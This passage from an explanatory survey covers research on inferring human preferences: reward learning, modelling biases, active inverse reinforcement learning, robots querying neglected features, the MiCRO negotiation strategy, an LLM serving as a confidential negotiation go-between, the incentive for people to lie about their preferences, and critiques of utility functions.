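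The researchers still had to pick one reward function for training. The feasible set always contains one that values everything equally, which is useless for training, so they chose the candidate that put the demonstrators furthest ahead of a baseline policy they assumed was much worse. When nobody knows the right limits, they suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. That check requires some independent sign of good performance.

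### Learning a person's biases

Rohin Shah and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a program could learn a person's biases together with their preferences, rather than rely on a list of known biases, which may be incomplete. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object that without some constraint on the kinds of mistakes people make, the program is not guaranteed to learn the right biases.

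One proposed constraint is resource rationality, the idea that much apparent irrationality comes from sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. A program that assumes this gives more weight to decisions people make after longer thought. If someone grabs a sandwich when in a hurry but orders salad whenever they have time to read the menu, the program would infer that they prefer salad.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this may succeed where a preference for simple explanations fails. If it does, it will be because of the assumption that people use their limited resources to get what they want. Considering how much thought a choice takes would not alone rule out the self-defeating coffee lover, because always finding the worst option takes as much thought as always finding the best.

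*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* allows for a different kind of error, the mistakes people make before they know what they like. If an observer assumes only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero over time, it can do almost as well as the person by treating their latest choice as the best one. However, it can't rank the other options.

To learn more, the observer can assume that the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula with a known β, based on reward estimates that become accurate over time. The observer then counts all the choices so far and applies the formula as if those estimates had always been accurate. For example, suppose a thriller is worth 1 more to a viewer than a comedy and β is 1. She chooses the two equally often for her first 100 films, then chooses thrillers 73% of the time. After 200 films, thrillers make up about 62% of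 her choices, and the observer infers a gap of 0.47. After 1,000 films, the observer infers 0.89, because her early choices are a smaller share of the total.

The paper proves that the average error of this method shrinks towards zero if the person learns fast enough and keeps choosing every option reasonably often. It reports no experiments with real people. Both versions depend on the person eventually learning to choose well, so neither would work for a viewer who settled on the films she liked least.

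### Choosing where to watch

An observer can also collect evidence that distinguishes between the remaining candidates. Watching a person in two sufficiently different environments can be enough, but demonstrations take effort to collect, and some environments reveal more than others. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an algorithm for choosing between environments. It first tries each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward function. It then identifies the parts that are still uncertain and collects the next demonstration in the environment where behaviour depends most on them.

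The researchers tested this with simulated experts, ten training environments and 100 demonstrations. They then measured the worst loss from using the learned reward function in 1,000 new environments. The table shows these losses multiplied by 100:

| How the algorithm chose environments | Training environments differed evenly | Training environments differed unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| By information from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
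| By information after trying each in turn | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| By an earlier active method | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Each in turn throughout | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| One fixed environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| One fixed environment, copying the behaviour | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Using a variety of environments mattered most, and choosing them carefully helped when some were much more informative than others. With only one environment, copying the expert worked better than inferring a reward function. In a separate test with 100 mazes, the version that chose mazes by how informative they were from the start did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. It often chose mazes with no route to any goal. The expert wandered randomly in these, which showed that all the squares it could reach were equally rewarding.

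The algorithm assumes that reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the expert follows the causal entropy model with a known α, and that the observer knows how each environment works. The simulated experts met these assumptions exactly. Better mazes would not help the observer tell a normal expert from one with reversed preferences and a reversed planner, because the two behave the same in every environment. The method also can't recover parts of the reward function that don't affect behaviour in any of the available environments, and it requires a new planning calculation for each environment.

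### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

People who demonstrate a task can't attend to everything. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright every time but pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the distance is unimportant or the person wasn't thinking about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use this variation to decide what to ask about. Their robot compares how much each feature varies across the demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations where a planner either controls or ignores it. A language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the features it is unsure about and requests more demonstrations.

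*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026), by the same team, replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot kept what it had learned about well-demonstrated features, discarded its beliefs about neglected ones and assumed that irrelevant ones had weights near zero. It then showed people the pair of movements whose comparison would be most informative. In simulations, this improved the learned reward by 13% over standard questioning after five questions and by 11% after ten. The largest improvement was 31%, after four questions with two neglected features.

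In a study with 12 people, the revised beliefs and an explanation of what to focus on each improved the learned reward significantly, and each made the other more effective. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. The researchers told the participants what the goals were and told the robot which feature it was missing, so the study tested whether people can convey preferences they are given, but not whether the robot can find out which features it is missing when people have their own preferences.

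The explanations also rely on the assumption that people asked to focus on one feature ignore all the others. Suppose the robot asks about its distance from a person, and the user picks the closer path because it keeps the cup upright. The robot would infer that the user wants it to come close. Even if users do ignore the other features, their answers don't reveal how to weigh the new feature against them. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but the learned reward later got worse. One participant preferred to balance the features for themselves.

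### Negotiating without a model of the counterpart

A negotiator can avoid inferring the counterpart's preferences altogether. In 2022, de Jonge introduced a strategy called MiCRO, short for "Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers", which works as follows:

1. Before the negotiation, rank every possible deal from best to worst for yourself.
2. On your turn, count how many different deals each side has proposed so far.
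3. If the counterpart has proposed at least as many as you, propose the next deal on your list. Otherwise, repeat one of your earlier proposals at random.
4. Accept an offer if it is at least as good for you as the worst deal you are currently willing to propose.

You also never propose or accept anything worse than having no deal.

Suppose both sides use MiCRO in the negotiation over A and B, and each issue must go entirely to one side. There are then only four possible deals. You and the counterpart each start by asking for everything. You then propose that you take A and it takes B. This is the second-best deal on its list, so it accepts, and you both get 0.8. You have found the best trade without estimating the counterpart's weights.

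The same rule also produces a deal if the counterpart has the same weights as you and your interests are exactly opposed, though not a good one for you. The counterpart rejects your second offer and proposes that it takes A and you take B. That is the next deal on your list, so you accept and get 0.2, while the counterpart gets 0.8. This happens because MiCRO matches the number of concessions but not their size, so your step from 0.8 down to 0.2 counted as one concession.

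MiCRO came ninth of 19 in the 2022 negotiation competition and second of 15 in 2023. Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025), in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, extended it to more than two parties. An agent now makes a new proposal only if every other party has made at least as many concessions, and accepting somebody else's offer counts as a concession too. They tested it in ten three-party scenarios against three earlier competition winners:

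| Agent | Average utility | Average utility when all agreed | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 0.814 | 0.875 | 93% |
| AgreeableAgent2018 | 0.805 | 0.817 | 98% |
| PonPoko | 0.796 | 0.881 | 90% |
| Atlas3 | 0.758 | 0.765 | 99% |

MiCRO's lead over the runner-up may be due to chance, but the other three strategies are far more complicated. MiCRO did worst in groups with PonPoko and another MiCRO agent, where it averaged 0.63. When all three agents used MiCRO, they averaged 0.84, and none could have done better by switching to one of the other three strategies.

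Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues conclude that the competition's scenarios are too simple to give sophisticated methods an advantage, and de Jonge offered MiCRO as a benchmark rather than a practical negotiator. MiCRO needs enough time to work down its ranked list of deals. A MiCRO agent that made ten offers in Hindriks and Tykhonov's service contract negotiation would never get past its ten favourites among the 810,000 possible deals.

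MiCRO comes closest to assuming nothing about what the counterpart wants. It still assumes that each new offer from the counterpart is a concession that should be matched. A counterpart with hundreds of nearly equal favourites could propose them one after another while giving up almost nothing, and MiCRO would respond by moving steadily down its own ranking of offers.

### Telling a neutral party

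Both sides could instead privately tell a neutral party what they want. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, from December 2026, reports an experiment in which 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web address. In half of the experiment, the language model GPT-4.1 interviewed each side privately after they had agreed on a deal, then suggested a replacement that took effect only if both accepted it.

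People have a reason to be open once the price is fixed. Before then, a buyer who urgently needs the address will hide the deadline, because the seller could use it to ask for more. Afterwards, the buyer can reveal the deadline and may learn that the seller wants a quick sale too. The paper cites an earlier procurement experiment in which suppliers knew which location the buyer preferred. Before the auction, 42% of bidders recommended that location, compared with 94% of winners afterwards.

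Both sides accepted the model's proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. The model left the price unchanged in all but two cases and added terms such as payment dates and help with the transfer, which few of the original deals contained. Participants who had the model as a go-between rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those who didn't.

Older negotiation software had less success with the same idea. In one study, 163 pairs had reached inefficient deals and could use software to improve them, but only 21 did. The software used numerical utilities that people had stated before negotiating and couldn't revise, and it required them to start bargaining again. The language model let people describe their interests in their own words, so it didn't need an additive utility or any other fixed form.

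The gains are uncertain because the researchers measured satisfaction rather than the value of the deals. The control group had no interview, so some of the improvement could come from the extra attention or from hearing that a proposal benefits both sides. The method also assumes that people know their interests and describe them honestly.

### Why people may lie to a go-between

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Lying in negotiations* that any fixed rule for turning two utility functions into a deal is open to lying. If you know your counterpart's true utility function and your counterpart reports it honestly, you can choose your favourite of the deals the rule could select with that counterpart, then claim a utility function that makes the rule select it.

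Take a go-between that uses the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains. In the negotiation over A and B, where having no deal is worth 0 to each side, the results are:

| What the two sides report | Your real utility | Counterpart's real utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both tell the truth | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| You claim weights of 0.21 on A and 0.79 on B | 0.87 | 0.51 |
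| You claim that every deal is worthless except taking all of A and 95% of B | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| You claim 0.21 and 0.79, and the counterpart claims 0.79 and 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The second row is close to the fixed-pie lie, because you claim almost the same priorities as the counterpart. If both sides do this, the go-between gives each side the issue it cares less about.

The lie in the third row works only because this go-between accepts any utility function. If it accepted only additive utilities, no lie could get you more than 0.875. So a go-between that assumes less about the form of preferences can let people gain more by lying.

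Armstrong considers several remedies for lying about preferences. Choosing one side at random to dictate the deal removes any reason to lie, but each side would then get only 0.5 on average. Each side could inspect the other's computer code or past behaviour, but this brings back the problem of inferring preferences. The two sides could also make lying harder by hiding their preferences from each other, since his proof requires the liar to know the honest side's utility function. A confidential go-between helps with this, though two people who have just negotiated already know something about each other. In the web address experiment, either side could also keep the original deal, which limited what an honest person could lose.

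### Do people have utility functions at all?

All the methods for inferring rewards described so far assume that a utility or reward function exists. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that such a function can fully represent what a person wants. Their first reason is that people may be unable to compare some options. They imagine someone choosing between a democratic country with a risk of severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither country without finding them equally good. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

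An observer could easily mistake a gap for indifference. Suppose somebody chooses each country half the time when asked repeatedly. Under the Boltzmann model, the two are equally good for that person. If β is 1 and the observer makes one of them better by 0.5, the model predicts that the person will now choose it 62% of the time, but someone with a gap might still choose it half the time. An assistant could reasonably decide for someone who is indifferent, but should probably leave a hard choice to the person. Gaps are also a problem for MiCRO, which needs a complete ranking of deals from its own user.

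Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that a sum of rewards for separate steps can't easily express the wish to keep a promise, because whether an action keeps a promise depends on what happened earlier. Finally, they think people construct their preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or health. A record of choices leaves out those reasons, so it is a poor guide to what someone would want in a new situation. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up this criticism and adds that current training methods for language models treat preferences as homogeneous and unchanging.

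There is a good defence of utility functions against the argument from gaps. Suppose you can't compare jobs A and B, but would like A slightly better with an extra day's holiday. You might swap A with the holiday for B, and later swap B for A without the holiday. Each swap seems acceptable, but together they leave you with one less day of holiday. You can avoid this by planning ahead and refusing any series of swaps that leaves you worse off than you could have been. But then someone with complete preferences could have made the same choices, so a utility function would describe your choices just as well.

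That defence is stronger for designing a machine than for understanding a person. A designer may lose little by giving a machine complete preferences, but people don't always plan their choices so carefully, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete. They accept the more practical defence that utility functions are compact and apply to new choices, but call them approximations at best. They suggest alternatives such as a separate score for each value or a range of utilities instead of a single number. These can represent more, but their flexibility also means that more candidates fit the same behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge this problem for unrestricted utility functions, which can express a promise but can also assign a utility of 1 to exactly what the person did.

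Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards for their roles, such as those of a good assistant, instead of satisfying preferences. The people affected would agree on these standards. The systems would then depend less on inferring any one person's utility function. Some inference would still be necessary because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the goals of the person it is meant to help.
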